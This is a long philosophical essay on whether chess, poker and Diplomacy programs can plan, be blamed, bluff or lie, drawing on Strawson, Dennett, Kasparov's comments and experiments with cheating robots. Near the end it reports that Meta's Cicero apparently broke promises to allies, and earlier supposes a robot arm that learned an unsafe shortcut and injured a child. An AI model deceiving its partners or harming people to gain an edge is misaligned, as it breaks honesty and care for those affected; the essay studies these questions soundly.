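The British philosopher P. F. Strawson explained this difference in his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*. He began with the feelings of people who deal with each other directly. Someone who treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me may hurt me as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but I will resent the second person much more, because resentment is a reaction to another person's ill will or indifference. Gratitude is a reaction to good will. Moral indignation, in Strawson's account, is resentment felt on behalf of other people.

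Strawson then distinguished two ways of defending someone who has caused an injury. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" excuse the injury, but we could still properly resent him on another occasion. "He's only a child" and "he's deranged" suggest that resentment is at least partly out of place because he is not yet, or not now, capable of ordinary adult relationships. People then tend to adopt what Strawson called the objective attitude, and think about how to treat, train or avoid him. They cannot quarrel with someone they regard in this way, though they may fight him.

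The grandmaster who didn't know about the hostage has an excuse. Deep Blue resembles the people Strawson exempts from blame, such as young children, but its exemption is more complete. A child gradually becomes someone we can blame, and parents treat her partly as if she already were. Scolding Deep Blue for its moves could not teach it to care about its opponents.

People swear at machines, and experimenters can find out how readily people blame them, but such feelings do not show that a machine deserves blame. A person can be hostile towards something without believing that it is answerable for what it does. Watson, for example, wrote in his introduction that he had loathed an American Nazi he saw in a television documentary, without regarding him as a member of the moral community. Resentment can also be mistaken, on Strawson's account. If a program has neither good will nor ill will towards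 its opponent, an opponent who resents its play as an insult has misunderstood it.

In *Mechanism and Responsibility*, his contribution to the same collection, Dennett objected that Strawson had conflated the decision to adopt the intentional stance towards something with the decision to treat it as a person, with the moral commitments this brings. A hunter may predict a tiger's movements by asking what it would be sensible for the tiger to do, without thinking he owes it anything. Similarly, Dennett wrote, we do nothing monstrous if we take apart a computer after playing chess with it. Saying that a program is trying to win therefore does not by itself give any reason to blame it.

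### What Dennett adds to beliefs and aims

Dennett's *Conditions of Personhood* lists six conditions for being a person in the moral sense, someone who has rights and is accountable. A person must be rational, have beliefs and desires that others can ascribe, and be something others take a certain attitude towards. Dennett thought that these three conditions occur together, and a chess computer meets them in his modest sense of the words. A person must also be able to take the same attitude towards others, communicate in words, and be conscious of himself in a special way. Each of these last three conditions depends on the one before it.

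Taking the same attitude towards others means having beliefs and desires about their beliefs and desires. Dennett calls these "second-order" and looks for them in cases of deception. Peter Ashley told him about a dog that wanted the chair Ashley was sitting in. She scratched at the front door, and when he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She seems to have wanted him to believe that she wanted to go out, but she may only have learned that scratching the door makes him stand up, which would not require any belief about what he believed.

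A chess trap raises the same problem. Shannon's program assumes that its opponent will always find the best reply. If it offers a rook and the opponent loses quickly by taking it, the program gains from his mistake, but it didn't choose the move to mislead him. A program would come closer to deception if it predicted that this opponent would misjudge the position and therefore chose a move that loses against best play. Even then, if the prediction came from a table of how often players at his level make mistakes, the program might be like a dog that has learned what scratching does.

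Wilson (1984), in *Functionalism and Moral Personhood*, thought that chess machines were a serious problem for Dennett. A player facing a strong one may find it useful to suppose that it intends him to believe, falsely, that it is following a certain plan. If usefulness is enough to justify that description, it may also be enough to make the machine a moral person. Dennett guards against this with a rule that we should ascribe the simplest beliefs and desires that account for the behaviour. Wilson replied that Dennett applies the rule arbitrarily, because he does not use it against ascribing beliefs in the first place.

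Wilson is right that usefulness to an opponent is a poor test of moral standing. That test would also allow a machine to be a person for one player but not for another who understood its design. A chess program's code is better evidence. Anyone who reads the code of Shannon's program can see that it stores the position and a score, but nothing about what the opponent believes.

Wilson also objected that infants and comatose patients fail Dennett's conditions, although we have strong obligations to them. This is a good objection if the conditions are meant to identify whom we must care for, but it doesn't count against them as conditions for blame, since we don't blame infants.

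Dennett relied on the British philosopher Paul Grice's account of communication. According to Grice, a speaker who means something intends the hearer to respond in a certain way, to recognize that intention, and to respond partly because of that recognition. A programmer who types instructions into a computer normally needs only the response, and so does someone who enters a chess move. The move changes what the program does next, whether or not the program recognizes any intention behind it.

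Self-consciousness matters because it lets people give reasons for what they do. Following the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, Dennett held that someone is responsible for an intentional action only if he was aware of it under the relevant description. The grandmaster who knows about the hostage is aware that he is both giving checkmate and causing a death. He can therefore say why he is doing it, and someone might argue him out of it. Dennett also required, following the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that a person be able to want different desires from the ones that now move him. The grandmaster may wish he cared less about the prize and try to talk himself into it.

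Deep Blue could do none of this. Dennett noted that it avoided searching the same line twice, but only because its designers had built that policy in. It could not criticize how it evaluated positions, and a plea to spare the hostage would have had no effect on it.

These conditions don't require ordinary human emotion. Dennett pointed out that, under the law, murder requires a guilty state of mind, such as a purpose or a belief, not remorse. Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could be guilty of murder. So Deep Blue's lack of fear doesn't by itself exempt it from blame. Its inability to consider moral reasons is a much better ground for exempting it.

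### A program that could have castled

Another common reason for refusing to blame a program is that it couldn't have done anything else. Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, rejected the general idea behind this. They held that even in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, people can truly say "I could have done otherwise" and can receive credit or blame for causing an event.

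The Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* quotes their comparison of such a universe to a computer playing chess. The computer's "random" numbers come from a fixed procedure, so if someone restarts it and runs the same program, it will play exactly the same varied series of games again.

Suppose two programs, A and B, play each other on this computer, and each loses a game because it failed to castle. (Castling moves the king to safety beside a rook.) A evaluated castling and gave it the same score as another move. It broke the tie with one of the computer's random digits. It would have castled if the digit was even, but the digit was 7. B never evaluated castling, because a programming error had left it off the list of moves.

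If we restart the computer and replay the games exactly, neither program will castle. But if we return each program to the same position many times, changing the number from which the computer generates its random digits each time, A will castle about half the time and B never will. This is a good reason to say that A could have castled and B could not.

"Could" also has a weaker sense. David McAllester, an AI professor quoted on the chess blog Boylston Chess Club (2005), suggested that "the computer could move pawn to king four" is true if the move is a legal option for the computer. In that sense, both programs could have castled.

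| Meaning of "it could have castled" | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| The rules allowed it to castle | True | True |
| It would have castled in some very similar situation | True | False |
| It might have castled in exactly the same situation | False | False |

Taylor and Dennett recommend looking at very similar situations. Their example comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who missed a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it. To find out whether he was right, we should consider cases in which the conditions were slightly different, not cases in which he had first taken years of lessons, because by that standard even a hopeless golfer could have holed it. For the same reason, we can't show that B could have castled by pointing out that it would have done so if somebody had corrected its code.

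This "could" is useful for judging play. A was able to castle, so its failure to do so was a lapse, while B's failure reveals a defect that will make it lose more games. A programmer who wants to improve them should correct B's list of moves and perhaps make A search further before it chooses between tied moves.

It is less clear that the same "could" is enough for moral blame. In *Determinism and Inevitability*, Steward (2006) calls Dennett's method of choosing similar situations "broad" and contrasts it with a "narrow" method that allows only identical ones. She argues that the broad method supports at best a heavily qualified version of his conclusion that determinism does not make everything inevitable. Someone who thinks responsibility requires freedom in exactly the same situation can agree that A could have castled in the broad sense but deny that A was free.

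But giving A that freedom would not make it more blameworthy. Suppose it settles ties with a Geiger counter, which detects radioactive decay, and physicists generally regard decay as truly random. Then A might have castled in exactly the same situation, but only because an atom might have decayed at a different moment. A would still not know that its choice mattered to anyone. So even if determinism excused people, it would not be the main reason for excusing A.

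### Moral agents without minds

Some philosophers of computing have asked whether a program could be a moral agent without a mind. The question matters more when programs control machinery. Dennett kept a 1981 newspaper report that a malfunctioning robot arm in a Japanese factory had pushed a repairman into another machine and killed him. He thought the death became news in Philadelphia only because the public imagined that a robot might have evil intentions.

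Suppose a chess program moves its pieces with a robot arm. It has learned from experience to start moving before its opponent's hand is clear of the board, because this saves time on its clock. Nobody at the company that makes the program has noticed. One day the arm breaks a child's finger.

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, would count this program as a moral agent. They define an agent as something that responds to its surroundings (interactivity), can change its state without an outside prompt (autonomy), and can change the rules by which it responds (adaptability). An agent is a moral agent if its actions can do good or harm. Shannon's program is not adaptable, since its piece values never change. A program that learns can qualify, even without an arm, if its moves can do harm, as they do in the hostage example.

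Floridi and Sanders call such agents accountable but not responsible. The program with the arm is accountable because the harm came from it, and people should retrain it, disconnect it or delete it. It is not responsible, because it has no state of mind for which it could deserve blame. "Accountable" here is close to a technical redefinition, and we can test it the same way as "nice" and "selfish". If we replace the word with its definition, the claim about the program is true, and useful to a company that might otherwise look only for a broken part. But it does not follow that the company is any less to blame for failing to test the arm near people.

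In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents*, Deborah Johnson (2006) holds that computers belong to the moral sphere because people design them to act on the world in particular ways, but that they are not moral agents because they have no intentions of their own to act. On her view, the arm's behaviour is morally important because it is part of what the designers and users did. This fits the injury well, since somebody chose to let the program adjust its own timing without a sensor for hands. It fits Deep Blue's moves less well, because IBM's purposes explain why there was a match but not who found the pawn capture. Johnson can accept that Deep Blue found it, as long as Deep Blue gets only causal credit.

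Kenneth Himma (2009) sets a stricter condition in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*. In his view, a moral agent must be able to choose freely and understand moral reasons, and nothing can do either without being conscious. Neither Deep Blue nor the program with the arm is a moral agent unless it is conscious, however much good or harm it does. Himma and Dennett would both excuse the program with the arm, but they could disagree about a machine that gave and accepted moral reasons in every situation. Dennett would take this behaviour as strong evidence that the machine was a person. Himma would still want to know whether it was conscious, which is much harder to find out.

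In *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, Thomas Powers (2013) rejects the requirement of consciousness and argues that a computer can be a moral agent if its own internal states, which are about something, cause actions that harm or benefit others. He warns against relying on ordinary talk, since people may say that a computer decides or acts by itself merely because it resembles someone who does. On his account, we need to know what happened inside the program. Deep Blue's internal states about the position caused its moves, so it could be an agent, but its moves in the match hurt nobody in a morally important way. The program with the arm also had internal states about the board and the clock, and they caused an injury.

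None of those states was about the child, which is the difficulty for Powers. A person who breaks a child's finger without thinking about her may be negligent, but only because he could and should have thought about her. The program could not represent a hand, so it could not have taken more care. If it had detected the hand, predicted the injury and moved anyway to save two seconds, there would be much more reason to say that it hurt the child knowingly. Whether it deserved blame would still depend on whether it could understand why saving two seconds was not worth breaking a child's finger.

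## How people talk about machines that play: match reports and experiments

Players and reporters describe a program's games in whatever words come to mind, even though philosophers haven't settled which of those words are true of a program. Garry Kasparov's comments are especially useful because he has talked about chess machines in public for decades and changed his account as he learned more about them.

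### Kasparov on Deep Blue

In a 1989 interview, reproduced in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Kasparov said that machines would always be tools and that none would ever beat him. He also said that no program would surpass human intelligence, which he took to include intuition and imagination.

On 10 February 1996, in the first game of their first match, Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where Garry Kasparov could easily capture it. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* (1996), Kasparov called this "a wonderful and extremely human move". The move broke up his pawns and opened the board around his king, but he could see no forced way for Deep Blue to win the pawn back. He had expected a computer to count the pawn's value and keep it. He wrote that he could "smell" a new kind of intelligence across the table, and that the machine played "beautiful,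 flawless chess" for the rest of the game.

Kasparov later learned that Deep Blue had calculated every line until it won the pawn back six moves later. He concluded that the computer "didn't view the pawn sacrifice as a sacrifice at all". This reassured him, and he then avoided giving the machine a definite target. Without a target, he wrote, the computer "drifts planlessly and gets into trouble".

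Kasparov uses performance words such as "wonderful" and "flawless" without qualification, but he is less consistent with psychological words. He puts "see" in quotation marks when he writes that a computer can't see the long-term consequences of a change in the pawns, but in the same sentence he denies, without quotation marks, that it can understand such changes. The denial depends on the ordinary meaning of "understand", because if the word were only a figure of speech when applied to computers, there would be little point in denying that they understand. People who say that a machine lacks psychological abilities therefore use psychological words as literally as people who sincerely apply them to machines.

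"Drifts planlessly" is a criticism only if the machine might have had a plan. We don't criticize a chessboard for lacking one. Kasparov was contrasting Deep Blue with a human opponent. When he slightly changed the order of moves in a well-known opening, Deep Blue could not match the position to its database and found nothing useful to do. He thought a human would have wondered what he was up to, decided that the change meant nothing, and carried on.

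Kasparov also asked whether a computer that makes the same move as he would, for completely different reasons, has made an "intelligent" move, but said he had no time to answer. The question does not arise for "good", because a move is good or bad however the player found it. "Intelligent" can describe either the move or the way somebody found it, and Kasparov had just discovered that it can fit one without fitting the other. A year later, in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, he described a choice between requiring artificial intelligence to copy human thinking and judging it by the end result.

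Kasparov did not always give the second answer. After losing the second game of the 1997 match, he said that Deep Blue had shown "signs of intelligence", although the scientists described it as only calculating. He has been firmer about moral words. In a 2026 Washington Post interview about AI in general, he said that humans "still have a monopoly on evil" and that a machine only amplifies the good or bad that people do (excerpted in Friedel, 2026, *Kasparov on machine intelligence*).

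### Deep Blue in the newspapers

Bloomfield and Vurdubakis (2008), in *IBM's Chess Players*, examined press coverage of both matches. They found that writers often compared the IBM machines to monsters and presented the games as a contest between humanity and machinery, usually in an anxious tone. They interpret selected quotations and do not count words, so their study does not measure how common each kind of description was.

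Bloomfield and Vurdubakis take one example from Leonard Barden, The Guardian's chess correspondent. Deep Blue crashed during the fourth game in 1996, and technicians took 15 minutes to get it working again. Barden wrote that the machine was "showing signs of strain" and that the problem seemed to have been stress, brought on by Kasparov's cautious play. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis treat this as typical of how people project human psychology onto a machine. But Barden also wrote that Kasparov, "unlike the computer", became visibly agitated, so he can hardly have believed that Deep Blue was anxious. He may have been joking, or he may have meant that the position had overloaded the machine.

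A study of news websites by Ryazanov and colleagues separates these possibilities. According to *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the study distinguishes an "anthropomorphism of convenience", which describes what a system does in non-technical terms, from genuinely projecting thought and feeling onto it. The first is close to shorthand and the second is literal use. A writer can use the same sentence for either purpose, and Barden's report is unusual in containing a clue to which is meant.

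The Sunday Times used a moral word in a 1997 headline, "Computer cheats at chess says champion". The allegation was that IBM's team had given the machine human help during the second game. If that had been true, the cheats would have been people. Correcting the headline would not have been pedantic, because someone who read nothing else could easily have been misled about who was accused.

Reports could also credit the machine with decisions it did not make. Under the match rules, the IBM operator could offer a draw, accept one or resign without consulting Deep Blue. In the fifth game of the 1996 match, Kasparov offered a draw, and the operator declined it "in the interests of science". Deep Blue then played several weak moves and lost. "Deep Blue turned down a draw" is false even if one accepts everything Dennett says about beliefs and aims, because the program had no part in the decision.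 Readers can see this only if they know how the match was organized.

Kasparov's beliefs about the machine also affected his play. He resigned the second game in 1997 in a position he could have drawn by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the opponent cannot escape. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis report the usual explanation, that he assumed Deep Blue had calculated far enough to rule this out. Deep Blue had missed the draw, but Kasparov was treating it as a player who sees everything of that sort.

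Other writers deliberately avoided psychological words. A 1997 commentary on the Washington Examiner's website says that programs built to imitate human thinking had been "a bust at chess" and that the successful machines "simply calculate". IBM talked in the same way, and Van Gelder thought the company had a commercial motive, since a company that hopes to sell computers for traffic control does not want the public to think of it as Dr Frankenstein. Plain mechanical language can therefore be as much a matter of presentation as talk of monsters.

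Chess experts seem to have been more relaxed. Maclean's (1996) quoted the British chess master David Levy as saying that Deep Blue "plays like Fischer", the former world champion Bobby Fischer. Levy explained that it played "very clear, direct moves". Anyone can check that explanation against the games, and it doesn't imply that the machine resembled Fischer in any other way.

### What grandmasters say about AlphaZero

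AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler and the Women's International Master Natasha Regan studied its games with DeepMind's help. Their book, *Game Changer* (2019), introduces it as "an exceptional chess player" and a powerful attacker with a creative style. One chapter is called "How AlphaZero thinks", and another explains its "fondness" for positions where the two sides' bishops stand on squares of opposite colours.

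Their book is unusually informative about what such words mean, because it prints the numbers behind them. For each position, AlphaZero's neural network estimates how likely each move is to be the best and what score to expect. A search then explores some of the moves further and revises the expected scores. Sadler and Regan show the state of this search at White's 30th move in a game against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, when AlphaZero had examined only about 64 positions. Three of the 19 moves they list are enough to show how it works.

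| Move | Network's first estimate for the move | Share of the search so far | Expected score after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop to d3 | 29.8% | 19.4% | 60.1% |
| Pawn to d5 | 10.2% | 7.5% | 87.1% |
| Queen to d2 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 72.6% |

They write that "In human terms, AlphaZero had a quick look" at the queen move, and that its first impression was positive. The "quick look" is 3 per cent of the search, or about two positions out of 64. The positive impression is the 72.6 per cent it gave the move, compared with 65.7 per cent for the position as a whole. They also say that AlphaZero's intuition about the bishop move was not borne out. The network had ranked the move first, but it came 17th of the 19 by expected score. These descriptions are shorthand for the figures, which they also give.

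Regan gave a similar explanation in an interview with the chess journalist Aditya Pai (2019), also titled *Game Changer*. She said that AlphaZero "likes" to open with the queen's pawn or the king's knight, and added that it gives itself a percentage score after each move and that these two score highest. She also said the differences were not large, a qualification that makes sense for percentages but that someone describing a person's taste might not think to add.

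"Fondness" is harder to translate. No part of AlphaZero is known to represent opposite-coloured bishops, and Sadler and Regan admit that the way it evaluates positions remains "a bit of a mystery". They use the word to summarize a pattern in AlphaZero's choices across many games. A reader can test it by checking whether AlphaZero keeps heading for positions with opposite-coloured bishops when it has reasonable alternatives.

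The commentators qualify some of these words but not others. In *Game Changer*, the DeepMind researcher David Silver says that training gives AlphaZero "something akin to 'intuition'", hedging the word and putting it in quotation marks. Yet in *AlphaZero*, an announcement on the company's website, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) write that the program "developed its own intuitions and strategies", with no hedge or quotation marks around "intuitions". They quote Sadler, who finds a "very human sense of consistent purpose" in its play and says that conventional programs "can drift" when there is nothing concrete to calculate. Kasparov had made the same complaint about Deep Blue 22 years earlier. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, in a review quoted in the publicity for Sadler and Regan's book, wrote that AlphaZero "seemed to express insight", but then dropped the "seemed" and wrote that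 it played "intuitively and beautifully".

The Go champion Lee Sedol had thought of AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, as a machine that calculated probabilities. After its 37th move in the second game of their 2016 match, he said without qualification, "Surely AlphaGo is creative." He presents this as a change of mind on a matter of fact. Kasparov, by contrast, had been impressed by a move and then became less impressed when he learned how the machine had chosen it. Silver and colleagues had an interest in quoting praise of their own programs, but that does not make Lee's remark less sincere.

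In all this commentary, nobody calls AlphaZero honest or blames it for anything. That may be only because the games gave no occasion for it, but experimenters can create one.

### Shapes, robots and the reasons people give

The best-known experiment on how readily people ascribe minds to things used a short film of moving shapes, not a machine that plays games. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around near a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked one group of 34 people to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in terms of geometry. Nearly all the others told a story about living beings, typically one in which the large triangle chased or bullied the other two.

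Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, cite the experiment as evidence that movement alone can lead people to see agency. The experiment should caution anyone who argues that a chess program wants the open file because it feels natural to say so, since viewers found it natural to say such things about triangles, which wanted nothing. But the viewers may not have been deceived. They were watching a kind of cartoon, and someone who says that a cartoon mouse is frightened does not believe that the drawing has feelings.

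Heider and Simmel told a second group, unlike the first, to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, and asked them what kind of person the large triangle was. The answers help show which movements look aggressive. They are not evidence that people spontaneously see triangles as persons, because the question assumed that the triangle was one.

In *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (2019), Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle described actions by a robot or a human, asked people to explain them in their own words, and classified the explanations. People used the same kinds of explanation for both, including ones that refer to beliefs and desires, but at somewhat different rates.

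The method can detect when a speaker attributes a mental state without using a psychological word. Suppose someone explains a program's capture by saying "because the bishop was undefended". This describes only the board, but it explains the move only if the program had registered that the bishop was undefended. An explanation such as "because a circuit was stuck" requires no such assumption. A speaker who avoids "wanted" and "saw" may therefore still be explaining the program's play in the way Dennett described, though we can't tell from the explanation whether he takes the program to have beliefs in any fuller sense.

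### A robot that cheats

In *No Fair!! An Interaction with a Cheating Robot* (2010), Elaine Short and colleagues had people play rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot. With one group, the robot played fairly. With a second, it occasionally announced that it had won a round it had lost. With a third, it occasionally changed its hand after seeing the person's, turning a loss into a win.

Players engaged more with the robot socially when it cheated, and ascribed more mental states to it. When it announced the wrong result, they tended to put this down to a malfunction, but when it changed its hand, they were more inclined to say that it cheated. Only changing its hand looked like something done in order to win, although in both cases the robot was following the experimenters' instructions and claimed a win it had not earned.

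The robot that changed its hand also moved more than the others, so the extra movement might have caused the effect. In *Evidence that Robots Trigger a Cheating Detector in Humans* (2015), Alexandru Litoiu and colleagues tested this with 83 participants. Their robot always changed its hand, sometimes to win, sometimes to lose, and sometimes to turn a win or a loss into a tie. If movement were responsible, all four changes should have had about the same effect. But people were much more likely to protest when the robot turned a loss into a win, and they rated it as less fair and honest. They were also more likely to report noticing the change.

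This is good evidence that people quickly notice when an opponent breaks the rules to their disadvantage, even if the opponent is a robot. It is weaker evidence of what they believe about the robot, because a player who shouts "You cheated!" may be reacting before he has thought. The ratings of honesty came afterwards, when people had had time to reflect, but the experimenters had supplied the word.

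### Lies, guilt and whether people mean it

In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), Markus Kneer gave people short stories in which a human or a robot said something in order to deceive. He asked whether the speaker intended to deceive, whether it lied and how much blame it deserved. People judged the robot much as they judged the human on all three points.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Michael Stuart and Kneer had each of 513 participants read about an agent that knowingly risked causing serious harm. The agent was a human, a group such as a company, or a robot controlled by AI, and the harm either occurred or did not. Participants' ratings of wrongness, blame, and what the agent knew and wanted were fairly similar for all three kinds of agent.

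Unexpectedly, people blamed the robot less when the harm occurred than when it did not. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once someone has been hurt, people become wary of excusing the humans responsible. If so, the participants considered both what they thought the robot deserved and what would follow from blaming it.

Stuart and Kneer also tested whether people meant it literally when they agreed that the robot knew of the risk. Participants could say instead that the robot had states such as knowledge only in a metaphorical sense, but on the whole they did not.

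This is the most direct evidence from these experiments on whether people mean such words literally, and it counts against the view that everybody is speaking loosely. But someone who says that the robot really knew could literally mean either of two things. They may mean that it had the information and acted on it, which is roughly what Dennett and McCarthy mean by such a statement. Or they may mean that it was aware of the danger as a person would be, which Searle would deny. Both kinds of speaker would reject the label "metaphorical". An experimenter could tell them apart by asking a further question, such as whether the robot could have been worried by what it knew.

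The story itself also affects the answers. Stuart and Kneer told participants about an agent that *knowingly* took a risk. Readers normally accept what a story tells them, so if it says that a dragon knows where the gold is, they will agree that it knows. In a related experiment with 347 participants, *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart varied how sophisticated an AI system was. Participants were more willing to say that the more sophisticated system knew of the danger, and they tended to shift blame from its human user to the system. So they were paying attention to what the machine could do, and their choice of words had consequences, in this case a benefit to the user.

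### Which answers people are allowed to give

The form of the question matters as much as the story. Suppose an experimenter asks participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agree that a chess program wanted to win. An average of 4 could mean that everyone half agrees, or that half chose 1 because they think programs want nothing and half chose 7 because they think it was obviously trying to win. A participant who thinks that the programmers wanted to win and the program merely calculated can't express that with a number.

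One remedy is to offer a mechanical description alongside the psychological one. Serena Marchesi and colleagues did this in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019). They showed people pictures of a robot doing things and had them move a slider between an explanation based on its design and one based on its mind. The average was about 41 on a scale from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental), so people leaned slightly towards the mechanical explanation when they were offered one. But moving the slider towards one explanation means moving it away from the other. Someone who thinks that Deep Blue chose a move by searching, and was also trying to win, has no reason to move it either way.

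Researchers can also prejudge the question by how they define anthropomorphism. DeVrio and colleagues define it as attributing human-like qualities to something that is not human, which leaves open whether the thing has them. Babel and colleagues describe it at one point as attributing human characteristics to systems "incapable of possessing them". By that definition every anthropomorphic statement is false, so researchers must know that a program can't have a quality before they can call a statement anthropomorphic. Researchers who use this definition assume that such statements are mistaken, so their experiments can't show it.

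Match reports don't have these weaknesses. Kasparov, for example, chose the word "planlessly" himself instead of picking a point on a scale. But journalists and authors write to entertain, people quote the most colourful phrases, and readers seldom learn what the writer would say if challenged. The experiments on lying and guilt also predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Many people now use programs that refer to themselves in phrases like "I think" and "I'm sorry". DeVrio and colleagues collected 395 examples of such output and sorted its human-sounding expressions into 19 types, but they did not measure what users came to believe.

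### Whether enough people can make it true

Suppose better experiments showed that almost everyone says that programs plan, want and know things, and means it literally. One could argue that this would settle whether programs really do these things, because words have only the meanings speakers give them. On this view, if competent English speakers regularly and sincerely apply "plan" to chess programs, then the word applies to them, and a philosopher who objects is like someone who insists that a decimated army must have lost exactly one man in ten.

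The reply is that people can share a mistake. For centuries most people sincerely said that the sun goes round the earth. Their agreement did not make this true, nor did it change the meaning of "goes round" to make it true. Likewise, if everyone says that Deep Blue wanted to win because they imagine that it longed for victory, they are all mistaken.

Both sides are right about some cases, and one way to sort the cases is to see whether speakers change what they say when they learn the facts. People who learn how the planets move no longer seriously claim that the sun goes round the earth, which suggests that the old statement was a mistake. If people learn exactly how a program works and still readily say that it plans, then ignorance of the mechanism does not explain their usage, and the case for a wider meaning is stronger.

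When Kasparov learned that Deep Blue had calculated the return of its pawn, he withdrew the word "sacrifice". He kept "intelligence" but called it "a weird kind, an inefficient, inflexible kind". Sadler and Regan had AlphaZero's numbers in front of them and were not mistaken about the mechanism, yet they still wrote that it "thinks". But they were able to replace some of their phrases with percentages, so their usage may be convenient shorthand rather than evidence of a new literal meaning. The argument from usage needs speakers who know the facts, are offered the longer statement, and reply that the short one was true as it stood. Stuart and Kneer's participants come closest, though they were judging a robot in a story and knew only what was in the story.

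## Programs said to have bluffed, lied or cheated

Researchers know much more about some real systems than Stuart and Kneer's participants knew about the fictional robot. They have published enough for outsiders to check how well the words "bluff", "lie" and "cheat" describe what those systems did. Bluffing is the mildest of the three charges because poker allows it and a player can bluff without saying anything false.

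### Bluffing in poker

A poker player bluffs by betting on a weak hand in the hope that an opponent with a better one will fold, giving up any claim to the pot. In 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at two-player Texas hold'em. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that the contest lasted 120,000 hands.

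Their next program, Pluribus, plays against five opponents at once. Brown and Sandholm (2019) tested it against groups of five professionals for 12 days. Across 10,000 hands, after a correction for luck, Pluribus won about five big blinds per hundred hands, which they consider a very high rate. (The big blind is a compulsory bet that one player makes before seeing any cards.) One of the professionals, Jason Les, called it "an absolute monster bluffer" (quoted in Synced, 2019).

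A simple case shows what good bluffing involves. Suppose that in the last round of betting the pot contains P, and a player bets B. Her opponent's hand beats all her bluffs and loses to all her strong hands. If he calls, he puts in B as well. He then wins P + B if she was bluffing and loses B if she was not. Let x be the share of her bets that are bluffs. On average, calling gains him

x(P + B) − (1 − x)B

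and folding gains him nothing. The two choices are equally good for him when x(P + B) = (1 − x)B, which gives

x = B / (P + 2B)

If she bets the size of the pot, B equals P and x is one third. If she bets half the pot, x is a quarter, and if she bets twice the pot, x is two fifths.

To see why she should aim for this share, suppose the pot and the bet are both $100. If half her bets are bluffs, he gains an average of ½ × $200 − ½ × $100 = $50 per call, so he should always call. If only a tenth are bluffs, he loses an average of $70 per call, so he should always fold, and her strong hands then win only the $100 already in the pot. If a third are bluffs, he does equally well by calling or folding. She wins $100 per bet if he folds and an average of ⅔ × $200 − ⅓ × $100 = $100 if he calls.

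Pluribus learned when to bluff by playing against copies of itself, starting with random play. After a practice hand, the program calculated how much more or less each alternative action would have won. It added the difference to a running total for that action and then chose actions with higher totals more often. Suppose that in the $100 example one copy never bluffs and the other always folds. With a weak hand, betting would have won $100 more than not betting, so the total for betting rises and the first copy starts to bluff. Once it bluffs too often, the second copy's total for calling rises, and bluffing starts to lose money. In a two-player game like this one, the average strategy over all the practice hands is guaranteed to approach a balance in which neither side can gain by changing. That guarantee doesn't extend to six players, but Brown and Sandholm found that the method still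 produced very strong play.

They call the running total "counterfactual regret". "Regret" has a technical meaning here, and anyone who replaces it with "difference in winnings" will predict the same bets.

Nothing in this procedure refers to deceiving anyone. The bluffs in the $100 example work just as well against an opponent who knows the strategy. He correctly believes there is a one-in-three chance of a bluff, but he still can't do better than fold or call at no profit.

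Pluribus keeps more information about its opponents' point of view than Shannon's chess program does. It tracks how likely it would have been to reach the present situation with each hand it might hold. These probabilities are what a well-informed opponent should believe about its cards. It then calculates what it would do with every possible hand, so that its bets reveal little about its cards, and plays the action for the hand it has. But it follows a fixed strategy and doesn't adjust to the habits of particular players. A person who bluffs because she has noticed that her opponent is timid comes closer to deceiving him than Pluribus does.

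Descriptions of Pluribus for the public have tended to imply that it has a mind. A caption from Carnegie Mellon University (2019) describes a hand in which it "recognizes that a pro poker player is likely bluffing, then calls". Readers could easily suppose that it noticed something about that player, when it had only calculated that calling would be profitable against the hands someone might hold in that situation. Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* reports that the program "doesn't see bluffing as a lie", which is true but suggests that Pluribus has considered whether bluffing is a lie.

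Les's remark is easier to defend. If bluffing means betting weak hands to win pots from better ones, Pluribus literally bluffs, and "monster" describes how well it does so. The remark wouldn't be a moral criticism even if it were about a person, because poker players accept that their opponents will bluff.

### Lying in Diplomacy

A bet doesn't state anything, so a player can bluff without lying. The board game Diplomacy gives players many more opportunities to lie. Seven players represent European powers, make deals in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. No rule requires them to keep their promises.

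In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, a program that played Diplomacy online against people and negotiated with them in written English. Its makers described it as largely honest. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in their survey *AI Deception* (2023), saying that Cicero had deceived its allies.

The two sides used different standards. In Cicero, one component plans moves and another writes messages that are meant to fit the plan. Its makers count a message as honest if it matches the program's plan at the time it is sent. But Cicero revised its plans as the talks went on, so a promise could be honest when sent and broken soon afterwards. Park and colleagues count a system as deceptive, without reference to its intentions, if it systematically causes false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal other than the truth.

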